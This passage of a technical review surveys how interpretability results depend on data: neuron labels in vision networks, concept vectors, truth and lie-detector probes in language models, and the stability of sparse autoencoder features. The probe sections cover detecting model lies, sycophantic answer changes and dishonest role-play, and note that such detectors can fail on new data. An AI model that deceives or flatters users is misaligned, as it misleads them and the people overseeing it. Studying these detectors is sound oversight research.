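| 386 | autobus | bus | 0.067 | 0.200 |
| 9 | plant | potted plant | 0.082 | 0.194 |
| 446 | pool table | TV | 0.193 | 0.086 |
| 239 | pool table | horse | 0.069 | 0.171 |
| 384 | washer | bicycle | 0.043 | 0.201 |
| 257 | tent | bus | 0.042 | 0.279 |

Pascal and ADE20k contain different things. Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal's images and 0.5% of ADE20k's. Pictures of the same kind of scene also differ. Pascal's bedrooms tend to show a person or an animal on a bed, while ADE20k's show the whole room.

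Explanations of whole classes also changed. Ramaswamy and colleagues fitted a linear model that predicts the network's output from the concepts present in an image. For ice-hockey arenas, the most important concepts were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard when the probe dataset was ADE20k, but plaything and road when it was Pascal.

Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that polysemantic units, which respond to more than one concept, explain few of the changes. If a unit is polysemantic, each dataset might reveal only one of its concepts. To check, they scored each of the 69 changed units for both of its labels on both datasets. Only 7 units passed 0.04 for both labels on the same dataset. Unit 239, whose labels were "pool table" and "horse", scored 0.011 for "horse" on ADE20k and 0.0 for "pool table" on Pascal.

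This check is limited because a unit can't score for a concept that a dataset lacks or calls by another name. Nine of the 69 units got the label "bus" from Pascal, and all nine scored exactly 0.0 for "bus" on ADE20k, apparently because buses are labeled "autobus" there. Rare concepts cause a similar problem.

### Why common and rare concepts lose

Suppose a unit's mask covers a share m of all pixels and a concept's outlines cover a share b, its base rate. The overlap can't be larger than the smaller of the two regions, and the union can't be smaller than the larger one. Therefore

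IoU ≤ min(m, b) / max(m, b)

Network Dissection sets m to 0.5%. A concept rarer than that can reach 0.04 only if b / 0.5% is at least 0.04, so b must be at least 0.02%. For a more common concept, 0.5% / b must be at least 0.04, so b can be at most 12.5%, the upper limit mentioned earlier. A concept outside this range cannot reach 0.04, however well the unit detects it.

Inside the range, the base rate determines how good the match has to be. If a share p of the mask falls on the concept, the overlap is pm, and

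IoU = pm / (m + b − pm)

Setting this equal to 0.04 and solving for p gives p = 0.04(1 + b/m) / 1.04.

| Share of pixels the concept covers | Share of the mask that must fall on the concept | Share of the concept that the mask must cover |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 4% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 23% |
| 0.5% | 8% | 8% |
| 2% | 19% | 5% |
| 5% | 42% | 4% |
| 12.5% | 100% | 4% |

These figures assume that the mask covers 0.5% of the pixels in every subset of images, but Network Dissection fixes that share only for the probe dataset as a whole. For each concept, it leaves out images that lack annotations for the concept's category. The mask may cover more or less than 0.5% of the remaining images, and the limits shift with that share.

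A unit's label can change with the dataset even when its response to each object stays the same. For example, a hypothetical unit fires on 30% of horse pixels and 10% of pool-table pixels in any photograph, and its mask covers 0.5% of each dataset. In a set of animal photographs, horses cover 1% of the pixels and pool tables cover 0.01%, so the unit's IoU is 0.25 for "horse" and 0.002 for "pool table". In a set of interiors, where horses cover 0.01% and pool tables cover 1%, the IoU is 0.006 for "horse" and 0.07 for "pool table", so the label changes from "horse" to "pool table".

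This unit is polysemantic by design, yet it would fail the check Ramaswamy and colleagues used, with scores similar to those of the real unit 239. The 62 units that failed may therefore include many polysemantic ones. Testing this would require a probe dataset with many examples of both concepts.

A new dataset can also change the mask itself. Network Dissection calculates each unit's threshold from the probe images, so a photograph that appears in two datasets may get a different mask in each.

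### Concept activation vectors

A concept direction doesn't have to line up with any unit, so it might depend less on the choice of probe images. One example is the concept activation vector, which is used in TCAV ("testing with concept activation vectors"), a method that Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues introduced in 2018.

1. Run labelled images through the network and record the activation vector h in one layer for each image.
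2. Fit a linear classifier that separates images with the concept from images without it. With logistic regression, the predicted probability of the concept is 1 / (1 + exp(−(v · h + a))), where the fit chooses the vector v and the constant a.
3. Keep v. It is perpendicular to the boundary between the two groups and points towards the images with the concept.

TCAV then measures the share of a class's images for which the class score would rise if h moved slightly along v. If moving along a "stripes" vector raises the "zebra" score for nearly all zebra images, stripes matter to how the network classifies zebras.

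Ramaswamy and colleagues fitted vectors for 32 concepts, once with ADE20k and once with Pascal. Each concept appeared in more than 1% of the images in both datasets. They scored each vector by its AUROC, the probability that a random image with the concept gets a higher reading than a random image without it. The vectors averaged 92.0% on ADE20k and 88.1% on Pascal, compared with 50% for guessing.

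Even so, the two vectors for the same concept pointed in very different directions. Their cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, averaged 0.078 according to the text and 0.087 according to the accompanying figure. The 32 individual values range from −0.024 for "rock" to 0.267 for "ceiling" and average 0.087. Two random directions in a 512-dimensional layer have a cosine within 0.09 of zero about 95% of the time.

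Two nearly perpendicular vectors can both detect the same concept if a layer stores the same information in more than one place. Suppose two coordinates both rise by 1 when a photograph contains a dog. In the first dataset, other things in the photographs make the first coordinate vary with a standard deviation of 0.5 and the second with a standard deviation of 2. In the second dataset, the two standard deviations are swapped. The best linear classifier weights each coordinate by its rise divided by its variance, which gives (4, 0.25) for the first dataset and (0.25, 4) for the second. The cosine between these vectors is 0.12. If the variation is normal and independent, each vector has an AUROC of 93% on its own dataset and 65% on the other.

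Two vectors with a low cosine can also rank images almost identically. For example, the vectors (1, 3, 0) and (1, 0, 3) have a cosine of 0.1, but if the second and third coordinates hardly vary from one image to the next, either vector could replace the other. Ramaswamy and colleagues report each vector's AUROC only on the dataset it came from, and their cosines alone don't show whether a "chair" vector from ADE20k would detect chairs in Pascal.

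Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, use a measure that can tell these two cases apart. It weights the cosine by Σ, the covariance matrix of the test data's activations, so that coordinates count only as far as they vary:

cos_Σ(v, w) = vᵀΣw / (√(vᵀΣv) · √(wᵀΣw))

The weighted cosine in the harmless example is 0.99 if the first coordinate has a variance of 1 and the last two have a variance of 0.001. For the two dog vectors it is 0.36, assuming half the test images contain a dog. Ying and colleagues applied the measure to directions for truthfulness in Llama-3.3-70B, a language model whose activation vectors have 8,192 coordinates but vary mostly along fewer than 100 directions. The weighted cosine accounted for 98% of the variation in how well a direction from one dataset worked on another, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. However, computing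 the weighted cosine requires a direction fitted to the second dataset, so it mainly helps explain failures after the fact.

Ying and colleagues also found perpendicular directions that each separated true from false statements in all their datasets. They fitted one direction, removed it from the activations, fitted another to what remained, and repeated this. Large models evidently store this kind of information redundantly, as in the dog example.

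### The illusion in BERT

Labelling a language model's neurons requires a corpus of sentences instead of a set of images. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) examined the sentences that most activated individual neurons in BERT, an early transformer from Google. The top sentences for neuron 221 seemed to share a different pattern in each of three corpora. Over four corpora, they found an average of 2.5 patterns per neuron. A researcher with only one corpus could reasonably have thought that neuron 221 had a single, simple meaning.

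The method uses no annotations, so differences in annotation can't explain this result. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute it to the geometry of BERT's activation space and the narrowness of ordinary corpora. Similar sentences tend to have similar activations, so the sentences farthest along a direction are often alike. Each corpus covers only a small part of possible English, so a new corpus puts a different group of sentences at the far end. Random directions produced the same illusion. Zhou and colleagues had similarly found that the top images for rotated directions looked meaningful.

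### Testing truth probes on other datasets

A linear probe is a concept direction with a cut-off. Researchers can measure transfer directly by fitting a probe to one dataset and testing it on another, a measure missing from the ADE20k and Pascal comparison. Many of these tests involve truthfulness, because a lie detector is of little use if it works only on the statements used to build it.

Some probes transfer well to new datasets. In 2023, Marks and Tegmark fitted one to true and false statements comparing two numbers, then tested it on statements about Spanish-to-English translations. It classified 97% of them correctly in both the 13-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) provides a baseline. A classifier given only the wording of the same number comparisons got 49% of the translations right, no better than guessing, so the original probe must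 have relied on something beyond wording.

Other changes of dataset make probes fail, sometimes systematically. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, fitted a probe to each layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." By layer 4, the probe separated true from false almost perfectly. They then tested the probes on negated statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia." In layers 4 to 10, the AUROC was close to zero, meaning false statements nearly always got higher scores than true ones. A probe that detected whether a city and a country belong together would make this mistake. The probes in the middle layers worked well on both kinds of statement.

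Poulis and colleagues found a different problem with counting. They fitted a probe to claims about how many of two cities are in a given country, and it scored 0.57 on claims about five cities. A probe fitted to the longer claims scored 0.82, so the activations did contain information about whether those claims were true, but the first probe used the wrong direction. Putting the question "Is the following correct?" before a simple fact also changed the fitted direction. In the early and middle layers, it was almost perpendicular to the direction fitted without the question.

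*The Geometry of Lies* (2026) lists other cues that earlier probes used in place of truth or deception, including the probability of the text, its style, and scenarios that involve deception. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compared eight published linear probes and found that they differed most in the data used to fit them.

Probes can also transfer poorly between datasets that cover the same task. *Grounding Probes* (2026) fits probes on RAGTruth, a dataset of AI-written text with errors marked, to detect made-up content. On another benchmark, HaluEval, the probes scored 0.84 to 0.94 for question answering but only 0.64 to 0.70 for summaries, although RAGTruth contains summaries too.

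### One truth direction or many

In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) argue that no single truth direction exists. They used seven sets of questions to fit probes that predict whether a model's own answers are correct. Their main results are for Qwen 2.5 7B. Probes for three sets of general-knowledge questions worked on one another's data, but those for biology and mathematics did not transfer. Most pairs of probe directions had a cosine similarity below 0.5, and pairs with higher similarity tended to transfer better (correlation 0.59).

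"Orthogonal" is too strong a word for these results. A cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees, and random directions in this 3,584-dimensional space would rarely have a cosine above 0.05. The correlation of 0.59 leaves about two thirds of the variation in transfer unexplained, and Ying and colleagues' results suggest that this is partly due to using the ordinary cosine.

Ying and colleagues take the opposite view, concluding that a general truth direction exists even where probes fitted to a single dataset miss it. They fitted probes to statements about definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics, and each probe worked well on the other four kinds. The probes failed on two kinds of lie, scoring about 0.55. In the first, the model changed its answer to agree with the user. In the second, the prompt told the model to act as a dishonest person, so a true statement went against what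 the user expected. A probe fitted to the second kind scored 0.28 on ordinary statements, well below chance. However, one probe fitted to all the data together did well on everything.

The joint probe is weak evidence for that conclusion. Azizian and colleagues found that a probe fitted to all seven of their tasks did about as well as the plain sum of seven separate probes. A sum of unrelated directions can work on every task that contributed to it without capturing anything the tasks share. A better test leaves one task out of the fit. When Azizian and colleagues did this, performance dropped substantially on every task. The transfer among the five kinds of statement is much better evidence for a shared direction. But it concerns statements given to the model, while Azizian and colleagues studied whether the model's own answers were correct, so both conclusions may be right for their own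 data.

A probe can also fail because no direction in the model's activations separates true from false statements in the new data. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, tested this by fitting new probes to altered statements. They added typos, negated sentences, rearranged them to sound like Yoda, and translated them into French and Spanish. On simple statements, the probes for Llama 3.1 8B scored at least 0.96 before the changes. Scores fell as the model assigned the text lower probability, and the same pattern held for the other model families. Choosing a better direction can't fix this, since each new probe was already fitted to the altered statements. Some of the fall may come from damage to the statements, because a typo in a city's name or a bad translation can remove the fact being tested.

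Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, tried to improve transfer by changing the labels. If correct answers tend to be shorter than wrong ones, an ordinary probe can succeed by detecting length. To prevent this, they added the word "True" or "False" after each answer and fitted the probe to predict whether that word was right. Correct and incorrect answers appeared equally often with each word, so the probe could not predict the label from length or style alone. They fitted all the probes to TriviaQA and tested them without further fitting on HaluEval and PopQA. The table gives AUROC for small non-linear probes.

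| Model | Labels | TriviaQA | HaluEval | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2b | Ordinary | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| | Balanced | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Ordinary | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| | Balanced | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Ordinary | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| | Balanced | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.57 |

The balanced labels did better in five of the six tests on new data, including two with Llama, even though they had done worse with Llama on TriviaQA. A good score on the original dataset is therefore a poor way to choose a probe for use on other data. The two versions also read activations at different tokens, so the labels may not account for all of the improvement.

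Non-linear probes also beat linear ones in five of six tests, which suggests to Bhandari and colleagues that one direction misses part of the information. Their labels may contribute to the gap. The correct output depends on whether the added word agrees with the answer's correctness, and a non-linear probe can compute that agreement from two separate signals, but a linear probe can't.

### Choosing probe data and measuring stability

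Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend probe images that resemble the network's training data. To measure the resemblance, they replaced the network's final classifier with one fitted to reproduce the original predictions on the probe images. The new classifier matched 75.7% of the predictions with ADE20k and 63.7% with Pascal. Because it could use all the activations in the last layer, they treat these figures as upper limits for any explanation built from the same images. The match was 89.3% for a bird-classification network with probe images from the same collection as its training data.

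This advice is hard to follow because few large datasets have concept labels. Following it also limits what we can learn from a unit's label, because probe images that match the training data show how the unit behaves on typical inputs. Someone investigating a failure may care more about unusual ones.

Oikarinen and Weng report that CLIP-Dissect can label a unit correctly even when no probe image shows the concept. It can do this because its candidate words don't come from the probe images. In Network Dissection, by contrast, a concept with no outlined pixels always scores zero. With CLIP-Dissect, a zebra unit might respond a little to horses and a little to striped cloth, and "zebra" might fit that mixture better than any other word. The label would still be a guess about images that nobody has shown the network, and confirming it would require photographs of zebras.

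Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, calculate how far a label can be wrong because the probe dataset is too small. They assume that the probe images are independent random draws from the population of interest. Suppose that, with 95% probability, every concept's measured score is within r of its true score. The winning concept's score may be too high by r and the best concept's too low by r, so the winner's true score is at most 2r below the best. For IoU, their bound is

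r = √( ln(2|C| / δ) / 2n )

where |C| is the number of candidate concepts, δ is the accepted probability of error, and n is the number of images in which the unit fires or the concept appears. With Broden's 1,197 concepts, δ = 0.05 and n = 2,500, the gap 2r is 0.09. Reducing it to 0.04 takes about 13,500 such images. Many of the labels from ADE20k and Pascal had a total IoU below 0.09. Those scores count pixels and the bound counts images, so the two scales differ, but a guarantee this loose would often leave several labels possible.

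Some measures are far less reliable for rare concepts. By the corresponding formula for AUROC, an equally reliable estimate takes about 250 times as many images for a concept that appears in 0.1% of images as for one that appears in half of them. In simulations with a concept this rare, IoU was much more accurate than AUROC for the same number of images.

Yan and colleagues also measure how stable a unit's label is. They resample the probe dataset 100 times, allowing repeats and keeping the size the same, and label the unit again each time. The most frequent labels form a set of candidates for the unit.

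| Network | Method | Runs that gave the most common label | Labels needed to cover 90% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Network Dissection | 79.2% | 2.08 |
| | CLIP-Dissect | 66.9% | 3.11 |
| ViT-B/16 | Network Dissection | 91.3% | 1.34 |
| | CLIP-Dissect | 51.2% | 5.93 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | Network Dissection | 27.8% | 6.99 |
| | CLIP-Dissect | 53.7% | 5.61 |

For a typical ConvNeXt unit, Network Dissection's most common label appears in little more than a quarter of the runs, so a single run is weak evidence about the unit. Stable labels can still be wrong. Network Dissection was most stable on the vision transformer, where Oikarinen and colleagues found that the method's labels predicted activations worst. However, the two studies prepared the transformer's activations differently.

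Yan and colleagues prove a lower bound on the probability that the candidate set includes the right concept. The proof assumes that this concept is on the original list and beats every other concept by a fixed margin. It also assumes that the 100 runs are independent, but they all reuse the same images, so the bound is probably too optimistic.

Resampling can't replace a second dataset. Repeated samples from ADE20k could show whether "pool table" scores only slightly higher than the other labels for unit 239, but they can't add images of horses that ADE20k doesn't already contain.

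## Sparse dictionaries as a replacement for single units

If unit 239 of the scene network responds to both horses and pool tables, no single label is correct for it, whichever probe dataset is used. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a dictionary of directions that can be labeled instead, usually several times as many as the layer has units. For reuse, each direction should represent one concept, and a second SAE trained on the same layer should find the same directions.

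### Why the dictionary is larger than the layer

Rotating the axes of a layer in superposition can't give every feature its own axis, because there are more features than axes. A larger dictionary can have a direction for each one. Let the columns of a matrix D be the dictionary's directions, and let the code z list the strength of each. When D has more columns than rows, infinitely many codes can satisfy h = Dz, where h is the layer's activation vector. If few features are present in any one input, we can look for a sparse code, meaning one with few non-zero entries. If the directions differ enough, only one such code exists.

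*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many dimensions are needed to recover concepts from a layer. If a model has d = 1,000,000 concepts, of which k = 100 are active at once, a nonlinear method needs on the order of k ln(d/k) dimensions, or about 920, while linear readings need about 20,000. A typical transformer layer has 4,096, which is enough for the nonlinear method but far too few for linear readings. These figures are rough, because both ignore constant factors and the first assumes random directions. Still, a concept can have its own direction in a layer even when a linear probe cannot recover it.

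### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, use the standard form of SAE. For an activation vector h, the encoder computes the code and the decoder turns it back into an approximation of h:

z = ReLU(W_enc(h − b_dec) + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Column i of W_dec is the direction of dictionary feature i, and zᵢ is its activation. Training adjusts both matrices and both bias vectors to minimize

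‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ

The first term penalizes poor reconstruction. The second, called the L1 penalty, favours codes that are mostly zero, and λ sets the balance between the two. Most training methods keep the decoder's columns at length one, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking z and lengthening the columns to match.

A TopK SAE drops the sparsity penalty. Its encoder keeps the k largest entries of the code and sets the rest to zero, so the user chooses the number of active features in advance.

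An SAE for the two-unit layer with features for a snout, a wheel and a letter can use the three directions w₁, w₂ and w₃ in both its encoder and its decoder, with no biases and k = 1. A slightly noisy photograph of a snout gives h = (0.9, 0.2), from which the encoder computes 0.90, −0.28 and −0.62. TopK keeps only the largest value, so z = (0.9, 0, 0), ĥ = (0.9, 0) and the squared error is 0.04. Both units were active, but the code has only one nonzero entry, which represents the snout.

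If snout and wheel both appear at strength 1 and k = 2, the layer holds h = (1/2, √3/2), and the readings are 1/2, 1/2 and −1. The code becomes (1/2, 1/2, 0), which rebuilds only h/2, whereas (1, 1, 0) would rebuild h exactly. A one-pass encoder can therefore miss the right code even when the dictionary is perfect. Searching for the best code separately for each input would find it but takes much longer.

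### Features in CLIP and DINOv2

Stevens and colleagues used ImageNet photographs to train SAEs on the activations of CLIP's image encoder and DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on images without captions. Both models have 768 activations per image patch, and each SAE's dictionary has 24,576 features. To look for a feature, a user highlights some patches of a picture, adds up their SAE codes, and looks at the photographs that most activate the strongest features.

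One CLIP feature fires on pictures of Rio de Janeiro's skyline, the Brazilian flag and the patterned pavement of Copacabana Beach, but not on Machu Picchu or the Argentinian flag. The closest DINOv2 feature also fires on the Brazilian pictures, but the ImageNet photographs that activate it most show lamps. Another CLIP feature fires on car crashes, crashed planes and cartoons of crashes. In DINOv2, these pictures are split among several features for visual details such as crumpled metal.

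Such features can also affect what a model does. When Stevens and colleagues reduced a "blue feathers" feature in CLIP's activations for a photograph of a blue jay, a classifier's prediction changed to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without blue feathers.

They attribute the difference between the models to CLIP's captions. That may well be right, but the two models were also trained on different images, and the evidence is a few hand-picked features. The weakest claim is that DINOv2 has no Brazil feature, because it rests on a search of one dictionary. Another dictionary trained on the same activations might contain that feature.

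### Two runs of the same recipe

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two TopK SAEs on the outputs of the sixth MLP in Pythia 160M, a small language model. Both had 32,768 features and received the same eight billion tokens in the same order. Only their random initial weights differed.

Like channels, dictionary features have no fixed order from run to run, so Paulo and Belrose paired them with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one matching with the highest average cosine. They matched the encoder and decoder directions separately. A feature counted as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a cosine of at least 0.7 each time. That allows angles of up to about 46 degrees, but random directions are almost never so close. The two SAEs shared 42% of their features. In a larger test, with a dictionary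 of 131,000 features for an MLP in Llama 3 8B, the share was 30%.

Some of the unshared features were interpretable. Paulo and Belrose had a language model describe each feature, then scored how well the description predicted where the feature fires. One feature fired on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1. The feature matched with it in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of 0.10 to it and fired on fragments inside longer words. A researcher who trained only the second SAE would have had no reason to suspect that the first feature existed.

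Even with nine SAEs, about 35% of a dictionary's features had no match in any of the other eight. If every feature had the same 42% chance of appearing in each new run, only about 1% would have gone unmatched. Some features must therefore recur in nearly every run and others in almost none, a difference that an average over all features hides.

### Which features come back

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured this one feature at a time. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, of which 64 were active per token. Again only the initial weights differed. They took one SAE as the anchor and estimated, for each of its features, the probability that it reappears in another run:

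p̂ᵢ = (number of other SAEs containing a feature whose decoder cosine with feature i is at least 0.7) / 95

The average was about 0.75, but few features were near it. Many reappeared in almost every run, and a smaller group in almost none. Gerasimov and colleagues call a feature stable if p̂ is at least 0.95 (at least 91 of the 95 other runs) and unstable if it is at most 0.05 (no more than four). For what appears to be the same setting, they report 52% stable and 10% unstable features in one place, and 45% and 8% in another. The unstable share fell at first with more training, then levelled off at about 8% after ten billion tokens.

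The researchers switched off random sets of features and replaced GPT-2's activations with what the SAE rebuilt from the rest. Switching off stable features did much more damage to both the reconstruction and GPT-2's next-token predictions, even though the test removed four unstable features for every stable one. An average stable feature fires on 0.44% of tokens and an average unstable one on 0.18%, so the four unstable features together also fired more often than the one stable feature they were compared with. These results are averages over ordinary text, so an unstable feature might still matter for the rare tokens on which it fires.

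Unstable features also tended to respond to spelling. Among features with accurate descriptions, the word "substring" appeared in 39% of descriptions of unstable features and 11% of descriptions of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32%. But an accurate description doesn't guarantee that a feature is stable. SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights also produced features with high description scores, but very few of those features reappeared in other runs.

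### The same subspace with different axes

An unstable feature may be missing from the next run, or the next run may divide the same part of the space differently. Suppose one SAE uses the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another uses (2, 2, −1)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3. The highest cosine between the two sets is 2/3, so no feature has a match at a threshold of 0.7, even though both sets span the same three dimensions.

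Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2. The leading directions of the unstable features in one SAE accounted for nearly as much of the unstable features in another SAE as that SAE's own leading directions did. Some of this agreement is expected by chance, because unstable features occupy about 450 to 500 of the layer's 768 dimensions by their measure of effective dimension, and even a random subspace of 450 dimensions would capture 59% of the squared length of randomly chosen vectors. In a second test, a classifier trained to recognize unstable features from their directions in one SAE worked almost as well on another, which is harder to explain by chance.

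Gerasimov and colleagues also reproduced the effect in artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty had generic directions, and SAEs recovered these almost perfectly in every run. The other twenty all lay in one plane, and each had only about a one in four chance of reappearing, although the runs did recover a similar plane. This shows that crowding features into a small subspace is enough to make them unstable, but they acknowledge that it doesn't show every unstable feature in GPT-2 has the same cause. Where crowding is the cause, labels for individual features don't carry over to a new run, although the subspace does.

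### Comparing 30% with 75%

The two headline figures measure the same kind of quantity, but the experiments differ in almost every other way. If each feature of the anchor reappears in 75% of the other runs on average, the anchor shares 75% of its features with an average run.

| | Llama 3 8B | Pythia 160M | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | MLP | MLP | Residual stream |
| Features in the dictionary | 131,000 | 32,768 | 16,384 |
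| Directions that must match | Encoder and decoder | Encoder and decoder | Decoder only |
| Average share of features found in another run | 30% | 42% | About 75% |

Requiring one-to-one pairing barely changes the matches, so it does not explain the gap. Gerasimov and colleagues let several features share a partner, and got nearly identical matches when they switched to the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs features one to one. Paulo and Belrose started with one-to-one pairing and found the same when they allowed sharing. Requiring the encoder directions to agree as well can only lower the number of matches.

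The effect of dictionary size is harder to judge. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in larger dictionaries. In Gerasimov and colleagues' tests on layer 7 of GPT-2, increasing the dictionary from 16,384 to 65,536 features left the stable share almost unchanged and lowered the unstable share from 8% to 5%. The same increase at layer 7 of Pythia 160M raised the unstable share from 6% to 47%. These results vary too much to predict from the GPT-2 figure what the looser rule would give for Llama.

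### Dependence on the training text

Training on the same data with a different seed produces a different dictionary. New data can also change the dictionary, because it has a limited number of entries and training favors those that reduce the error most often, so rare concepts may not get an entry.

In the chat model Qwen 1.5 0.5B, the difference between the average activations on harmful and harmless requests gives a direction connected with refusing. Two SAEs for the model's middle layer had the same size, settings and amount of training text, but one was trained on web text and the other on chatbot conversations. A single feature from the chat-trained SAE approximated the refusal direction better than a combination of 32 features from the web-trained one. For approximating this direction, the choice of text mattered more than whether the activations came from the chat model or its base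 version.

This barely showed up in general measures of quality. On chat text, the chat-trained SAE accounted for 81% of the variance in activations and the web-trained SAE for 75%. On web text, the chat-trained SAE accounted for 74% and the web-trained SAE for 81%. The comparison used only one dictionary of each kind on one small model, so the seed could explain part of the difference. Even so, anyone using a ready-made dictionary on a specialized subject should first check that its training text covered that subject.

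### One feature for "answerable"

A dictionary feature is easier to reuse if it captures a concept wherever the concept occurs. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* with answerability, meaning whether a question can be answered from the information given. They used SAEs with 131,000 features from a public collection for the language model Gemma 2. They looked for the single features that best separated answerable from unanswerable questions among 2,000 from SQuAD, a set of questions about passages. They also fitted linear probes to the residual stream, then tried both the features and the probes on other datasets.

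On new SQuAD questions, the best features were right about 80% of the time and the probes about 90%. The probes had an advantage here because they could adjust a weight for every dimension, while the features were already fixed. Neither method was reliable on other datasets. At the later of the two layers tested, several features and the probe did well on equations, which are unanswerable when a variable has no value. A few features matched the probe on IDK, a dataset similar to SQuAD. On questions about celebrities, some features did fairly well and the probe did badly. The features failed on yes-or-no questions from the BoolQ dataset. Rewording the prompt made no difference to either method.

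Heindrich and colleagues also searched each dataset separately and found features for each that were over 80% accurate. Luck can't explain this, because the best of 131,000 useless features would reach about 60% at most on datasets of these sizes. But these features were different from the ones found by searching SQuAD. Combining several SQuAD features raised accuracy on SQuAD but not on the other datasets.

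Heindrich and colleagues conclude that good features exist but the usual search method misses them. The datasets may instead test different concepts. In the celebrity set, the unanswerable questions ask the age of a person with a made-up name, so a feature for familiar names would score well without any connection to answerability. A feature that detects undefined variables would likewise score well on the equations. If so, there may be no single feature that works on every dataset for a better search to find.

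### New combinations of known concepts

A dictionary might also fail when familiar concepts appear together for the first time. Barin-Pacela and colleagues studied this in artificial data, where they knew the true features. If the training data contain feature 1 with feature 2, and feature 2 with feature 3, but never 1 with 3, a classifier for feature 1 can score well by relying partly on feature 2. Testing it on features 1 and 3 together reveals this reliance.

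SAEs did badly on the new combinations, and more training data didn't fix it. To find the cause, Barin-Pacela and colleagues replaced parts of the system one at a time. They gave the true dictionary to FISTA, an algorithm that searches for the best sparse code for each input. FISTA classified about 97% of the new combinations correctly, so the task was solvable. They then ran FISTA on the dictionary that an SAE had learned, and recovery hardly improved. The main problem was therefore the learned dictionary, whose directions were far from the true ones.

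An older method, which alternates between searching for codes and updating the dictionary, did better on small problems. With up to 500 true features, it reached 92% on new combinations, compared with 83% for a linear probe on the raw activations. With thousands of features, it couldn't learn a good dictionary either.

The differences were small on real activations. In eight text-classification tasks with Gemma 2 2B, classifiers using the older method's codes averaged 95.8%, those using raw activations 95.6%, and those using a TopK SAE's codes 94.6%. None of these tasks involved new combinations, because no public dataset holds back known combinations of concepts in natural text. The failure on new combinations has so far been shown only on artificial data.

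*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* compared SAE features with ordinary probes under harder conditions, including scarce data, wrong labels and test data that differ from the training data. Barin-Pacela and colleagues cite it as finding that the SAE features did worse than simple linear probes.

### Making dictionaries more repeatable

The simplest remedy is to choose a different sparsity rule. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several on GPT-2. JumpReLU, in the middle of this table, gives each feature its own learned threshold.

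| SAE | Active features per token | Variance explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |

ReLU dictionaries trained with the old L1 penalty are by far the most stable but reconstruct worst. Poor reconstruction doesn't fully explain their stability, since TopK with half as many active features reconstructs better and is still much less stable. JumpReLU seems to offer the best trade-off, with about a third as many unstable features as TopK and almost the same reconstruction quality.

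Another remedy is to train several SAEs and keep the features they share. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features from many runs, removed near-duplicates, and initialized a new SAE with the 16,384 features most likely to reappear. After brief further training, it reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary SAE and had far fewer unstable features. On a standard set of tests, it was slightly better at finding known concepts with a single feature (0.673 against 0.656) and slightly worse at two tasks that involve removing concepts. A modest number of runs was enough, but each requires training a full SAE. Some features became less stable during the further training, which suggests that unstable directions help somewhat with reconstruction.

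*Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) instead restricts the directions that features can take. The method summarizes the activations with 32,000 cluster centres and requires every dictionary feature to be a weighted average of these centres, with no negative weights. A relaxed version allows small departures from the average. On DINOv2, the relaxed version explained 89.3% of the variance, and an ordinary TopK SAE explained 89.5%. The average cosine similarity between matched features in different runs was 0.927 for the relaxed version and 0.542 for TopK.

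That is a large gain with almost no trade-off, but it comes with some caveats. The published code starts each feature at one of the cluster centres, so runs that share the centres start from the same dictionary, which would make them agree more. The archetypal features are also more alike. Their strongest shared direction accounts for about 17% of the dictionary's total squared length, against less than 1% for TopK, so a high cosine is easier to reach by chance. Fel and colleagues tested only vision models. When Gerasimov and colleagues tried the method on text, they couldn't get competitive reconstruction.

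All these remedies aim at a repeatable dictionary. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, point out that the codes can still differ when the dictionary is the same. The triangle of snout, wheel and letter shows how, if codes may be negative. Snout and wheel together give h = (1/2, √3/2), and so does the letter alone at strength −1. To rule out such cases, they ask that the dictionary roughly preserve the length of a code:

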